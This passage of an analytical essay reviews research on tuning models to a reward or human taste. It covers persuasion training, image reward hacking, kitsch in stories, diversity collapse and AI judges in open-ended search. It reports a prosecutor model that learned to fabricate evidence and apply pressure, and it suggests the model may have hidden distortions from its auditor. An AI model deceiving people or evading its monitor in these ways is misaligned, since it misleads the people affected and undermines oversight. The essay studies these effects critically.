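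In *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026) found a much larger effect. They used records of criminal trials at the Old Bailey in London between 1674 and 1913. One model played the prosecutor and had to argue from a fixed list of evidence. A second model played the juror and reported, after each of three arguments, how likely it was to convict. The prosecutor's reward was the rise in that probability, plus a small bonus for using the right format.

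Training made the prosecutor far more successful against a juror who started with a 10% probability of convicting. The average rise in that probability went from 0.49 to 0.86 for the smaller of the two main models and from 0.37 to 0.86 for the larger one. Fabricated claims per trial went from about one to more than six. The models also fabricated more in two tasks they weren't trained on, persuading a buyer to view a house and giving nutrition advice.

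Logical argument was also associated with larger shifts in the juror's belief, although misrepresentation, pressure and false information were among the tactics with the strongest association. The reward did not distinguish honest from dishonest persuasion, so training could favour whichever effective tactics were easiest to find.

The models could not always tell that their fabrications were false. Wei and colleagues asked them whether fabricated claims from the trials were true according to the evidence. As training progressed, the models became worse at recognising fabrications, even though those from late in training were the easiest to recognise as false. The models did even worse when they had to answer as the prosecutor.

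The experiment did not include any people, and a human jury might have been harder to convince. But when Wei and colleagues had the model that played the juror audit the transcripts, it flagged the fabrications. This suggests that the juror was fooled less because it lacked ability than because it had different instructions or information. A person asked whether a speech is convincing, rather than whether it is accurate, may be in much the same position.

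### What reduced the fabrications

To discourage unacceptable tactics, Wei and colleagues described the acceptable and unacceptable ones in the model's instructions. In some versions, they also trained the model on examples of honest persuasion before reinforcement learning began. For the smaller model, examples written by a stronger model cut the number of unacceptable tactics at the start of reinforcement learning by 45%. But most of this benefit disappeared once training rewarded only the juror's belief. The models sometimes listed the unacceptable tactics correctly in their written reasoning just before using them.

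Training the models to detect fabrications did not help either. They became almost perfect at detecting them, but used about as many unacceptable tactics as before. The reward still favoured false claims, even when the models could recognise them.

Changing the reward worked better. Wei and colleagues subtracted 0.3 from the reward for each kind of unacceptable tactic the auditor found in a trial, a large penalty given that the juror's belief can rise by at most 0.9. After 200 training steps, the two models used 57% and 55% fewer unacceptable tactics. Adding the stronger model's examples increased the reductions to 72% and 61%. Pressure and threats declined more than false or distorted claims, perhaps because a model can stop pressuring people without finding anything new to say, but an honest argument is limited to the available evidence.

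The penalty limited how much more persuasive the models became. They improved by about 27% and 26%, or by 31% and 49% with the examples. Models trained without a penalty had improved by about 76% and 132%, although they started from different instructions. Some of this reduction is unavoidable, because part of the earlier gain came from making things up.

The reductions may also be overstated. The same auditing model supplied the penalty during training and counted the unacceptable tactics afterwards, so if the prosecutor had learned to phrase its distortions in ways the auditor missed, the count would have fallen even though the distortions continued. A second auditor not used in training, or a few people given the list of evidence, could check for this.

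## What do image and story generators drift towards when tuned to human taste?

Wei and colleagues' auditor could compare a prosecutor's speech with a list of evidence. There is no such list for pictures and stories, so developers trying to improve them depend heavily on what people like.

### Tuning an image generator on a score

Many image generators start with random noise and remove it in small steps until they have a picture that fits the user's prompt. To tune one to human taste, developers need a reward model for pictures. A common one is HPS (Human Preference Score). Its developers took CLIP, a network that measures how well a picture matches a caption, and trained it further on people's choices between pictures. Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026) report in *Beyond VLM-Based Rewards* that developers increasingly use larger models that handle both text and images, and that these are more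 accurate but cost more to run.

Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Pref-GRPO*, describe a popular way to train on such a score. For each prompt, the generator makes a group of pictures, and the reward model gives picture $i$ a score $R_i$. The method converts the score into an *advantage*,

$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \mathrm{mean}(R)}{\mathrm{std}(R)}$$

where the mean and standard deviation are those of the group. Training then makes the steps that led to above-average pictures more likely and the other steps less likely, with a penalty for drifting away from the starting model, as in RLHF for text.

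Suppose four pictures score 0.301, 0.302, 0.303 and 0.304. Their advantages are −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34, the same as if they had scored 1, 2, 3 and 4. A trivial difference in scores therefore changes the generator as much as a large one. Wang and colleagues call this an illusory advantage and blame it for much of what goes wrong later. It explains why training keeps changing the pictures when their scores are nearly tied, but the reward model must determine the direction of the change.

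### What goes wrong as the score rises

In Wang and colleagues' experiments, tuning on HPS led to over-saturated colours. Tuning on another reward model, UnifiedReward, made pictures unnaturally dark, even though their scores kept rising. People are unlikely to want both, so these faults probably come from the reward models.

The damage can start late. Ba, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment*, tuned a generator on CLIP alone and tracked two models of human preference, HPS and HP, that played no part in the training:

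| Training steps | CLIP (the reward) | HPS | HP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | +0.03% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| 200 | +3.40% | −0.08% | −0.05% |
| 300 | +6.56% | −2.58% | −1.00% |
| 400 | +7.27% | −2.78% | −4.38% |

For the first 200 steps, the pictures matched their prompts better with almost no loss in predicted preference. After that, each gain in the reward came with a drop in predicted preference. The two preference predictors, HPS and HP, agree with people's choices on about 73% and 88% of test pairs, so a fall in both is fairly good evidence that the pictures got worse, though asking people would be better.

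Ba and colleagues attribute part of the problem to some prompts having lower maximum scores than others. A picture of an office corridor may never score as high as one of a mountain sunset, and they argue that training towards the same target for every prompt forces the generator to take shortcuts. In the formula they analyse, the target can't be the cause because it is a constant and doesn't affect the direction of training. But it is plausible that once the images for a prompt can't be made any better, only shortcuts can raise their score.

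Hong, Kao and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*, compared different kinds of reward. They tuned the generator Janus-Pro for about 3,000 steps on HPS, on an object detector that checks whether the requested things are in the picture, or on a model that judges whether the picture fits the prompt. Each run mainly improved the scores closest to its own reward. Tuning on HPS produced vivid, over-saturated pictures with less accurate content, and the scores began to collapse soon after step 1,200. The other two rewards produced simple scenes centred on the requested objects, with lower scores for beauty. Combining HPS with the detector gave steadier gains, but the colours were still too strong.

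Every reward also left pictures with badly formed objects, such as twisted tennis rackets, duplicated limbs and a human body merged with a bear's head. To see whether reward models can detect such flaws, Hong and colleagues collected 202 pairs of pictures, each with one flawed picture and one sound one:

| Reward model | Sound picture scored higher | Tie | Flawed picture scored higher |
|---|---|---|---|
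| HPS | 108 | 0 | 94 |
| Aesthetic Score | 84 | 0 | 118 |
| ImageReward | 133 | 7 | 62 |
| Object detector | 46 | 143 | 13 |

HPS did little better than chance, and Aesthetic Score, which predicts how beautiful a picture is, did worse than chance. The detector usually gave both pictures the same score, presumably because it still classifies a twisted racket as a racket.

Hong and colleagues regard the malformed objects as a universal form of reward hacking, but it is less clear that tuning caused them. On the WISE benchmark for image generators, the HPS-tuned version scored higher than the original for realism (0.45 against 0.36), beauty and matching the prompt. Janus-Pro may have drawn twisted rackets before tuning, and rewards that can't detect them would not have trained it to stop.

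### Exploiting the reward model or exploiting people

Ba and colleagues define reward hacking in image generation as rising scores for pictures that people judge to be worse. This definition covers a search that exploits the reward model's errors, but not one that exploits people, who go on preferring its pictures at a glance. The effects reported for pictures can be sorted roughly as follows:

| Effect | First response from people | What the search probably exploited |
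|---|---|---|
| Extreme saturation or darkness | Dislike | The reward model |
| Malformed objects | Dislike, if they notice | The reward model, and perhaps hurried raters |
| Very simple scenes | Unclear | The detector, which does not measure taste |
| Unusually attractive faces | Higher ratings than for photographs | People, if tuning produced the faces |

An effect can also move from one group to the other. If raters tend to choose the more colourful of two ordinary pictures, a reward model may learn that more colour is always better. Tuning then makes pictures more colourful than any the raters saw, just as the oystercatcher's plaster dummies went beyond the range of real eggs. But people reject the lurid pictures, unlike the oystercatcher, which still prefers the giant egg. The search exploits a real human preference at first, and later the reward model's mistaken extension of it.

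The strongest evidence that generators produce what people like at a glance comes from faces. In *Generative AI Produces and Transmits Beauty Bias*, Alvero, Dennison and colleagues (2026) asked 27 generators for images of people of various backgrounds and occupations, without mentioning their looks. Then 550 American adults rated a sample of these faces and photographs of real people from 1 to 7. The photographs averaged 3.10. All 23 generators with enough rated faces averaged higher, by 0.34 to 2.06 points.

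Automatic measures of attractiveness missed some of this drift. By these measures, the gap between Midjourney's faces and photographs shrank from 0.88 to 0.36 standard deviations over three versions, but in people's ratings it grew from 0.97 to 1.62 points. A developer who checked only the automatic scores would have thought the newer faces were more ordinary.

Most of these faces are probably not supernormal stimuli. On the two main automatic measures, professional fashion models still scored higher on average, although about 23% of the generated faces scored above the median fashion model. It is also unclear whether tuning made the faces attractive, because the generators differ in their training images, filters and tuning, and Alvero and colleagues could not separate these causes.

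Attractive faces can also do harm that a viewer's rating does not measure. In a hiring experiment with 570 people, participants who had seen generated faces chosen for their attractiveness rated the same real candidates as less trustworthy and less suitable for the job than other participants did. Retouched photographs did not have this effect. The generators also seem to amplify unequal standards of beauty. On one automatic measure, White faces scored 0.23 standard deviations higher than Black faces in photographs and 0.61 higher in generated pictures.

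### The "AI look"

Many generated pictures have shiny surfaces, waxy skin, bright light and heavily blurred backgrounds. A blog post, *the rise of opinionated models* (2025), calls this the "AI look" and summarises an explanation from Krea, a company that makes image generators. Krea thinks developers concentrated on correctness, such as drawing the right number of fingers, neglected style, and relied on the same few automatic measures of beauty. Krea found that one of these measures, LAION Aesthetics, favours women, blurred backgrounds, soft textures and bright images. Developers use it to help choose training images, so its bias can shape a generator before anyone tunes it.

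Krea also blames pooling everyone's preferences. Suppose half of all users love fashion photography and half love minimalist drawings. Each user gives their favourite style 9 points, the other style 3 and a bland compromise 7. If these points act as scores in the Bradley–Terry model, the compromise wins 55% of comparisons against either style. A generator tuned on the pooled choices will therefore move towards the compromise, which everyone rates 7, although it could make images that each user rates 9 by finding out which style they prefer.

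Generated pictures can spread the look further when developers train new models on them. Lee, Millon and colleagues say in *Krea 2 Technical Report* that even a small share of such pictures biases a model, because they are easier to learn than real ones. Lee called their style unusually sticky in a talk summarised by AI Engineer (2026). A model trained to copy another model's pictures soon makes attractive ones, but they can recognisably resemble the other model's work.

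Krea sells an alternative to the AI look, so it has a commercial interest in its explanation. But according to Black Forest Labs' *FLUX.1 Krea [dev]*, the model that the two companies built together to avoid over-saturated textures did about as well in human preference tests as the closed model FLUX1.1 pro. If people strongly preferred the usual look, the new model should have done worse. It may have made up for the change in other ways, since the two models differ in more than texture. Still, the result suggests that filters, automatic scores and copying are more likely causes than viewers' preferences, at least for the glossy textures.

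### Kitsch

Stories offer a clearer case of people preferring the suspect result. *LLMs Generate Kitsch* (Klinge, Ortlieb and Koller, 2026) takes its definition of kitsch from the philosopher Tomas Kulka. Kitsch depicts a subject that stirs ready-made emotions in most people, such as love or nostalgia. The depiction is competent and conventional, so everyone recognises the subject at once, and it adds little to what people already associate with that subject. One of the paper's examples is an Eiffel Tower fridge magnet, which people buy to remember how they felt in Paris.

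Klinge and colleagues argue that language models produce kitsch because of how developers train them. Models that learn to predict the next word favour common phrases and themes, and RLHF then rewards whatever most raters like. The researchers also argue that the models have no artistic intention, but this can't explain how readers responded in their experiment, because the readers didn't know who had written what.

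The experiment used ten winning stories from a competition for very short fiction, each about 500 words long. GPT-4o summarised the premise of each story and then wrote a new story from the summary alone. In the main study, 101 people chose one of four definitions of kitsch, read pairs of stories, and said which story was kitschier and which they enjoyed more. They found the AI story kitschier in 59.5% of the comparisons, but the definition mattered a great deal:

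| Reader's definition of kitsch | Readers | AI story judged kitschier |
|---|---|---|
| Emotionally charged | 35 | 85.1% |
| Easy to read and understand | 17 | 70.6% |
| Bad art | 22 | 31.8% |
| Quirky, for a particular taste | 27 | 42.2% |

The first two definitions are close to Kulka's. Readers tended to enjoy the AI story more whichever definition they used, and preferred it in 67% of comparisons overall. For readers who defined kitsch as easy reading, kitschiness and enjoyment went together. They preferred the AI story 80% of the time when they thought it was the kitschier one, and 52% of the time when they thought the human story was.

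GPT-4o's summaries may have made the AI stories more sentimental. One human story opens with a man secretly drinking on a park bench. The summary described a parent's "heartbreaking guilt and despair", which had already lost much of the original's restraint. In the story GPT-4o wrote from it, the father clutches his dead daughter's stuffed lion and finally resolves to change. A human writer given the same summary might have been equally sentimental, so it would be useful to have people write from the summaries too.

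Klinge and colleagues also tested only ten pairs of stories and one language model, which they did not compare with a version from before RLHF. The experiment therefore shows that readers can enjoy a story more and still find it kitschier, but it doesn't show that tuning on preferences made the model's stories kitschy. Readers also didn't report which stories they still remembered a month later. Even kitsch can have substance, as the Eiffel Tower magnet does for someone who still smiles at it after ten years.

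### Do readers prefer AI-written work?

Klinge and colleagues review several studies in which people rated AI work highly. In a 2024 study by Porter and Machery, people liked poems by ChatGPT 3.5 more than poems by human poets, and were more likely to think a human had written the AI poems. They seem to have liked the AI poems because those were more straightforward. In a 2023 study by Ayers and colleagues, ChatGPT's answers to medical questions were rated higher than doctors' answers for both quality and empathy.

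Other studies in the review are weaker evidence on whether people prefer AI work to human work. Zhao and colleagues found that readers preferred stories written entirely by a language model to stories that alternated between human and AI passages, but the mixed stories may have been less coherent. In a study of paintings, most raters mistook AI paintings for human ones, but this does not show that they liked the AI paintings more.

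The poetry result is the most relevant to selection by taste. If readers choose poems they understand at once, a model tuned on their choices will learn to write such poems. A difficult poem, like art that leaves people uncertain at first, is unlikely to score well on a single quick rating.

### Why raters' taste narrows a model's range

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, argue that raters prefer familiar text even when it is no better, a tendency they call *typicality bias*. They write the reward for an answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ as

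$$r(x,y) = r_{\text{true}}(x,y) + \alpha \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x) + \epsilon$$

Here $r_{\text{true}}$ is how well the answer does its job, $\epsilon$ is noise, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$ is the probability that a language model gives the answer before any tuning. The model has learned to predict enormous amounts of text, so this probability is a measure of how typical the answer is. If $\alpha$ is positive, raters reward answers for being typical.

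Leaving out the noise and putting this reward into the RLHF objective, with penalty strength $\tau$, gives the tuned model

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)^{\,1+\alpha/\tau}\; e^{\,r_{\text{true}}(x,y)/\tau}$$

The exponent is greater than 1 whenever $\alpha$ is positive, so the most likely answers become even more likely. Suppose a model produces three equally good jokes about coffee 50%, 30% and 20% of the time. With $\alpha = 0.5$ and $\tau = 0.25$, the exponent is 3, and the shares become 78%, 17% and 5%. Without typicality bias, the shares would stay the same.

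To estimate $\alpha$, Zhang and colleagues took 6,874 pairs of answers from HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated answers for correctness and helpfulness. The answers in each pair addressed the same prompt and had the same correctness rating. The more typical answer still tended to get the higher helpfulness rating. Their estimate of $\alpha$ was 0.57 or 0.65, depending on the model used to measure typicality.

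This is good evidence that raters favour text that language models find likely, but weaker evidence of a bias. Among equally correct answers, a clearer or better organised one can be more helpful, and clear writing may also be easier to predict. Some of $\alpha$ may therefore belong in $r_{\text{true}}$. The estimates also use the average log-probability per token, whereas the formula uses the log-probability of the whole answer, so we can't use them to determine how large the exponent is in practice.

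Raters who see only one or two stories at a time can't notice that a model's stories have become more alike. In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) had versions of the open language model Olmo 3 write 16 stories for each prompt. By a measure of how much their meanings differed, the 16 stories amounted to about 6.9 distinct ones before tuning and about 2.6 after. An AI judge still preferred the tuned models' stories to the original model's more than 97% of the time. In one tuned version, the wording became more varied even as the meanings converged, so each story could seem fresh to someone who read only that one.

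### Sameness without human taste

Preferences are not the only cause of this narrowing, and in Olmo 3 they may not be the main one. Karouzos and colleagues measured the variety of meaning across 15 tasks after each stage of training, as a percentage of what the original model had:

| Stage | Version trained to reason step by step | General version |
|---|---|---|
| Imitating example answers | −62 | −38 |
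| Training on preference pairs | −4 | −23 |
| Rewards for checkable success | +4 | −5 |
| Variety left | 38 | 34 |

The largest losses of variety came from training on other models' answers. The reasoning version learned from the answers of only two other models, while the general version also learned from a broader set. Another group of versions skipped the first two stages and kept 93% of the original variety. Some of the lost variety was not worth keeping, because the original model's answers differed partly by being wrong in different ways.

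Human taste could still be a cause, because the models that wrote the example answers may have become narrow through their own tuning, and Olmo 3 could have inherited this. But some of Olmo 3's preference pairs came from an AI judge, so even the variety lost in preference training doesn't measure the effect of human raters. The pattern also varies between models. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) reports that some lose most of their variety from preference training, and that on some tasks models are more varied than they should be.

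A story can recur because of a model's training data, even if raters had no special liking for it. Some language models keep writing about a lighthouse and a character called Elias. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) describes work by Hamilton and Mimno that traced this habit in one open model to 3,053 stories in its training data.

Variety can also shrink when a model retrains on its own output and nobody selects anything. Suppose each generation fits a bell curve to ten random samples from the previous generation's curve, using the average squared distance from the sample mean as the new variance. The new variance is on average nine tenths of the old one, because a small sample tends to miss the extremes. After 20 generations, the expected variance is 12% of the original. *When Sample Selection Bias Precipitates Model Collapse* (2026) explains that such a collapse is inevitable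 if each generation's output completely replaces the earlier data, but that keeping the real data and adding to it can stabilise the process. Retraining on the outputs people pick also shifts the model towards what they prefer. Since variety can shrink with or without that shift, sameness alone doesn't show that a loop has been following anyone's taste.

### The case for pleasing most people

A developer could reasonably reply that the purpose is to make things most people like. Klinge and colleagues acknowledge that psychologists have begun to treat kitsch more neutrally than philosophers do. Ortlieb and Claus-Christian Carbon theorize that familiar, easy art meets a need for security and difficult art a need for autonomy, and that people want more of the familiar kind when they feel vulnerable. Someone choosing a condolence card, for example, probably doesn't want challenging art. Lee and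 colleagues want image generators to explore more styles, but they also accept that a single polished style is effective in a production tool.

This argument is strong when applied to a single card or picture. Critics who dislike sentimental stories have not shown that readers will regret them, and a reader's enjoyment is at least some evidence of value.

Popularity can be a fair aim for a single picture or story and still be a poor guide to what a generator should produce overall, especially if the generator writes a large share of what people read. Each reader may get the story they would enjoy most that evening, while all of them get nearly the same story. Ratings can't show this because readers compare individual stories, never the whole supply. Ratings also leave out people outside the audience, such as the job candidates who looked worse beside generated faces.

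## Does replacing the human judge with a model of human interest help?

A person choosing stories or pictures stops after a few dozen. In the Picbreeder records that Earle and colleagues examined, half of all sessions lasted 11 generations or fewer. A model can keep judging for as long as someone pays for it. In the team's rebuilt Picbreeder, a run that published about 10,000 pictures cost around $10,000, or roughly a dollar for each session of 20 screens.

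A language model may also contain a lot of knowledge about human interest. It was trained on enormous amounts of text in which people describe what fascinates and bores them, so nobody has to turn that knowledge into a formula.

### How OMNI uses a model of interest

OMNI (Zhang et al., 2023) is a method for choosing which tasks a learning program, or agent, should practise next. It first estimates how fast the agent's performance on each task is changing. To do this, it tests the agent regularly and keeps two running averages of its success rate on each task, one of which reacts more slowly. The size of the gap between them, after some adjustments, is the task's *learning progress*. The gap is large for tasks the agent is learning or forgetting, and zero for tasks it always fails or has fully mastered.

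An agent that chooses tasks only by learning progress can waste its time. A household robot could keep improving at laying out cutlery in slightly new arrangements and never learn to cook. OMNI therefore gives a language model a description of the environment and a list of the tasks the agent already does well, and asks which other tasks people would find interesting. It then multiplies the weight of every boring task by 0.001. If 15 interesting tasks and 90 boring ones all show the same learning progress, this filter cuts the share of practice spent on boring tasks from 86% to 0.6%.

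Zhang and colleagues compared OMNI with choosing tasks at random and with using learning progress alone. The table shows how many tasks the agent learned in a typical run:

| Environment | Random choice | Learning progress | OMNI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crafter, a flat version of the game Minecraft | 4 | 55 | 82 |
| BabyAI, a grid of rooms with written instructions | 1 | 4 | 8 |
| AI2-THOR, a simulated kitchen | 0 | 2 | 13 |

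The researchers took 15 tasks from the game Crafter, such as collecting wood, and added 90 repeats, such as collecting wood three times, which they labelled boring in advance. The language model's filter worked almost as well as one based on these labels, so it could recognise repetition. The agent learned more of the boring tasks with OMNI (about 68, against 46 with learning progress alone), presumably because an agent that can collect wood once can soon do it three times.

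The kitchen result is harder to interpret. GPT-4 invented OMNI's tasks there and wrote the code that checked whether the agent had completed them. The other two methods used randomly generated tasks with up to ten steps, and most of those tasks were too difficult. OMNI's lead may therefore come from easier tasks as much as from more interesting ones.

### Does a learned judge escape Goodhart's law?

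Zhang and colleagues proposed OMNI as an alternative to hand-written novelty measures, which searches keep exploiting, but they acknowledge that searches will probably exploit a learned judge too. If someone trained a task generator to produce whatever the language model rated interesting, the model's ratings might eventually stop being a good guide. They suggest updating the model with new human feedback.

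OMNI's experiments did not test this. In Crafter and BabyAI, the language model only sorted a fixed list of tasks, and in the kitchen experiment, nobody trained GPT-4 to write tasks that a judge would approve of. The results show that a language model can usefully filter tasks, which is much easier than judging them in a long selection loop.

A learned judge probably makes fewer crude mistakes than a formula. For example, a language model would be unlikely to accept an empty list as a successful sorting of numbers. But a learned judge's remaining mistakes are harder to find in advance, because nobody can find them by reading through millions of connections, as Karl Sims could read his formula for walking.

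### Fooling images and Innovation Engines

A search can find such mistakes quickly. Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014), in *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, bred pictures using the image classifier AlexNet as the judge. AlexNet had learned from 1.3 million photographs to sort pictures into 1,000 classes. For each class, the search kept the picture that AlexNet assigned to it with the most confidence. It then picked one of these pictures at random and mutated it, and the mutant replaced the kept picture in any class where it scored higher.

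The pictures came from the same kind of network as Picbreeder's. After 5,000 generations, AlexNet's median confidence across the classes was 88%, similar to its confidence in real photographs, and for many pictures its confidence was at least 99.99%. But most of the pictures didn't look like the objects AlexNet classified them as. The "starfish" combined the orange of a starfish with the blue of water, and the "baseball" had red stitching on white.

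The generator could draw recognisable objects, because people on Picbreeder had bred them with the same encoding. AlexNet often labelled those pictures much as their breeders had. But the search found easier ways to score well than drawing recognisable objects.

AlexNet had learned only to tell classes apart. The probability that such a classifier estimates for a picture $x$ is, by Bayes' rule,

$$P(\text{starfish} \mid x) = \frac{P(x \mid \text{starfish})\,P(\text{starfish})}{\sum_{c} P(x \mid c)\,P(c)}$$

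Suppose the starfish term is $10^{-900}$ and the terms for all other classes add up to $10^{-904}$. The picture is extremely unlikely as a photograph of anything, yet the formula gives a 99.99% probability of starfish. A judge that also estimated how likely the picture was to occur at all could have rejected it, but Nguyen and colleagues knew of no such model that worked on large photographs at the time.

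Many of the pictures also repeated one element many times, and when the researchers erased some of the copies, AlexNet's confidence often fell a little. A real object rarely has a dozen copies of the same part, but the extra copies still tended to raise AlexNet's confidence, much as added stripes drew more pecks from gull chicks.

Nguyen and colleagues tried two repairs. When they averaged the confidence of three different classifiers, the search still reached at least 90% in 231 of the 1,000 classes. They also retrained classifiers with the fooling images as a separate class. For a classifier of handwritten digits, 15 rounds of retraining made no difference. For AlexNet, one round cut the median confidence that a new search could reach from 88% to 12%. But the retrained network also put 45 of 70 recognisable Picbreeder pictures in the class of fooling images. It had partly learned to detect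 the generator's style, so as a judge it would have rejected good pictures as well as bad ones.

The researchers entered some of the fooling images in a selective competition at the University of Wyoming Art Museum, which accepted and displayed them. In 2015, they proposed *Innovation Engines*, which search for new pictures by using a trained classifier to measure how different two pictures are. A classifier may rate all screens of static as similar, so the search is less likely to keep collecting them. In 2023, Zhang and colleagues, including Clune, cited the work among earlier attempts to measure qualities such as novelty. They thought these measures often went wrong when optimised.

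### The Twitter cropping contest

A 2021 contest tested a model of human attention that Twitter had used to crop photographs for its previews. The model predicted where people would look most, and Twitter cropped around that point. Yee, Tantipongpipat and Mishra (2021) explain in *Image Cropping on Twitter* that the model had learned from public datasets of where people look in pictures. They also found that choosing only the highest-scoring point can amplify small differences. If one face scores 0.51 and another 0.50, the preview always centres on the first, although people would look at both about equally.

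Users had complained that Twitter's image crops favoured white faces, and the company's own analysis found a 4% departure from equal treatment in that direction, according to the BBC's *Twitter algorithm prefers slimmer, younger, light-skinned faces*. Twitter then offered prizes for finding other biases. Bogdan Kulynych, a graduate student in Lausanne, won $3,500 for an entry that subtly altered computer-generated faces and measured how the predicted attention changed.

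The changes that raised the score made skin lighter or warmer and smoother, and often made the face slimmer, younger or more stereotypically feminine. These effects varied more than the headlines suggested. HotHardware's *Twitter Image Crop Algorithm Shows Racial, Age And Body Type Biases* reports that the face became more feminine in a quarter of cases and younger in 18%.

Twitter concluded that models amplify society's expectations of beauty. This is plausible, since the model had learned from people's eye movements, but Kulynych measured only the model's predictions. An eye-tracking study with the original and altered faces could show whether people look longer at the altered ones.

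In *Auditing saliency cropping algorithms*, Prabhu, Whaley and Birhane found that Twitter's model often cropped full-length photographs of women in a way that suggested a male gaze. The photographs had backdrops covered in logos, and Yee and colleagues note that the model also gives high scores to text. Some of the crops may therefore have centred on a logo behind the woman's body. Those crops would be just as offensive, but they would result from the model's high scores for text and not from copying how men look at women.

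### Picbreeder with AI judges

The fullest test of an AI judge in an open-ended search is the rebuilt Picbreeder. In most of Earle and colleagues' experiments, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, a model that accepts both pictures and text, acted as every user. In each session, it branched from one of up to 100 published pictures or started from scratch, chose parents for 20 generations, and published one picture with a title. Separate copies of the model rated the published pictures from 1 to 5. Each run had 2,000 sessions, and the researchers ran each setting six times, each with a different sequence of random mutations.

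They compared the resulting archives with the human one using several measures. One, *semantic recall*, uses a network that matches pictures with words to find the best picture in an archive for each of 1,824 names of everyday things. The archive scores well if these pictures match their names closely.

*Visual coverage* measures variety. It selects 100 pictures $c_1, \ldots, c_{100}$ that lie far apart according to another network, and then finds how large a circle around each one has to be for the circles to include the whole archive:

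$$r = \max_{x}\; \min_{i}\; d(x, c_i)$$

A larger radius $r$ means a more varied archive, whether or not the pictures are any good. *Semantic coverage* applies the same measure to one-sentence captions written by Gemini.

| Who picked | Semantic recall | Visual coverage | Semantic coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody (random picks) | 0.080 | 0.612 | 0.692 |
| AI judge | 0.087 | 0.614 | 0.696 |
| AI judge with 1,000 personalities | 0.088 | 0.665 | 0.734 |
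| People | 0.089 | 0.681 | 0.730 |

The AI judge made up roughly three quarters of the difference between random picks and people in recall, but did barely better than random picks in variety. Even the recall result overstates how well the AI judge did, because it was instructed to evolve pictures of familiar objects, whereas people on Picbreeder could pursue whatever they liked.

The AI judge also kept choosing similar images. Its archives contained dozens of slight variations on the same foxes and fishbones, and when the researchers gave it a memory of the last ten steps, it produced a huge number of soda cans seen from above. Replacing a quarter of its picks with random actions raised visual coverage to 0.638 and semantic coverage to 0.717 without reducing recall, so the judge's preferences were probably limiting the search.

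Two lineages that ended in a picture of a car show the difference. People got there by way of a face, an eye and a frog. The AI judge went from an abstract bird to a car seat, a dashboard and a hood ornament. Two lineages prove little, but the human one fits the idea that people notice when a picture has turned into something else.

Other models did worse. Gemini 3 Pro, a newer model, scored lower on recall than Gemini 2.5 Pro and often got stuck on mushroom shapes. Smaller Gemini models drifted towards fine, noisy patterns, and two open models from the Qwen family produced almost nothing else. Later models may be better judges, but the result for Gemini 3 Pro shows that this isn't guaranteed.

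### A thousand personalities

Thousands of people with very different tastes used Picbreeder. One prolific user liked clean, simple shapes, while others preferred insects or faces. To imitate this variety, Earle and colleagues had a language model write 1,000 short personality traits and gave the judge a random one in each session. The traits included searching for the yellow of a lemon rind and searching for a visual representation of jealousy.

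Visual coverage came close to the human level, and semantic coverage exceeded it by less than the margin of error. But 10% to 20% of the archive consisted of fine, mostly grey patterns that the researchers could not interpret. These patterns were almost absent from the other settings. Earle and colleagues compare them to adversarial attacks, inputs designed to fool a model. They suspect that a pattern with no clear subject may satisfy many personalities at once, with one judge seeing jealousy in it and another a wailing siren.

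Some of the patterns may have a more innocent explanation, since one of the traits was a fondness for bad television reception, and a judge with that trait should pick static. To test the first explanation, Earle and colleagues suggest captioning the same pattern repeatedly to see whether the descriptions vary.

The patterns also cast doubt on the semantic coverage score. Gemini 2.5 Pro both picked the pictures and wrote the captions used to measure their variety. If its captions give every patch of noise a different meaning, an archive full of noise will score high. Captions from a different model would be a better check, and captions written by people would be better still.

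The experiment also gives evidence about why the networks behind Picbreeder's pictures are so tidy inside. Earle and colleagues examined a skull that an AI judge had bred. Changing single connections in its network usually left it looking like a skull, which was not true of the network that Kumar and colleagues had trained by gradient descent. But no single connection neatly opened the mouth or closed an eye, as some did in the skull that people bred. This suggests that much of the tidiness comes from growing networks by small mutations, and perhaps some of it from human judges. However, this evidence comes from only one skull, which was cruder than the one people bred.

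### Why agreement on ordinary pictures is not enough

Models' judgements of what is interesting partly match people's. Abdullahu and Grabner (2025), in *Visual Interestingness Decoded*, compared how people and OpenAI's GPT-4o judged 1,000 Flickr photographs. They first asked whether each photograph was interesting, but both the people and the model nearly always answered yes. They then made 2,500 pairs of photographs and asked which one in each pair was more interesting, with five people judging each pair.

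In 36% of the pairs, GPT-4o chose whichever photograph came second, even after the researchers swapped the order. On the remaining pairs, it agreed with the majority of people 66.2% of the time. Agreement was 73.8% when at least four of the five people chose the same photograph, and 56.5% otherwise. If we count the discarded pairs as coin tosses, overall agreement falls to about 60%.

People disagree with each other too, and even a model trained directly on their choices predicted their other choices only 77.5% of the time. When the researchers ranked all the photographs from the answers, the human and GPT-4o rankings had a correlation of 0.59. GPT-4o also predicted people's choices better than the other methods the researchers tried, including a model of beauty and the number of comments on Flickr. The people earned one cent per judgement and gave reasons such as "very nice", so GPT-4o was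 matching quick reactions rather than considered opinions.

Even much higher agreement with people would not make a model a safe judge for a search. A model that wildly overrates 1% of ordinary pictures would do very well in a test on random ones, yet the picture it rated highest out of 100 would be an overrated one 63% of the time. The test is even less informative when the search mutates pictures, because after many rounds it can reach pictures unlike any in the test.

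High accuracy on ordinary images did not protect Nguyen and colleagues' digit classifier from being exploited by search. It misread fewer than 1% of ordinary handwritten digits, while AlexNet got about 43% of ordinary photographs wrong. Yet when the search changed pictures pixel by pixel, the digit classifier's median confidence reached 99.99% within 200 generations, while AlexNet's was only 22% after 20,000. The tasks are too different for a fair comparison between the two classifiers.

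A model's performance can drop even when nobody is searching for its mistakes. *Modeling Saliency Dataset Bias* reports that the best models of where people look perform nearly as well as possible on familiar collections of pictures. When researchers train a model on one collection and test it on another, performance falls by around 40%.

### What a model inherits, adds and lacks

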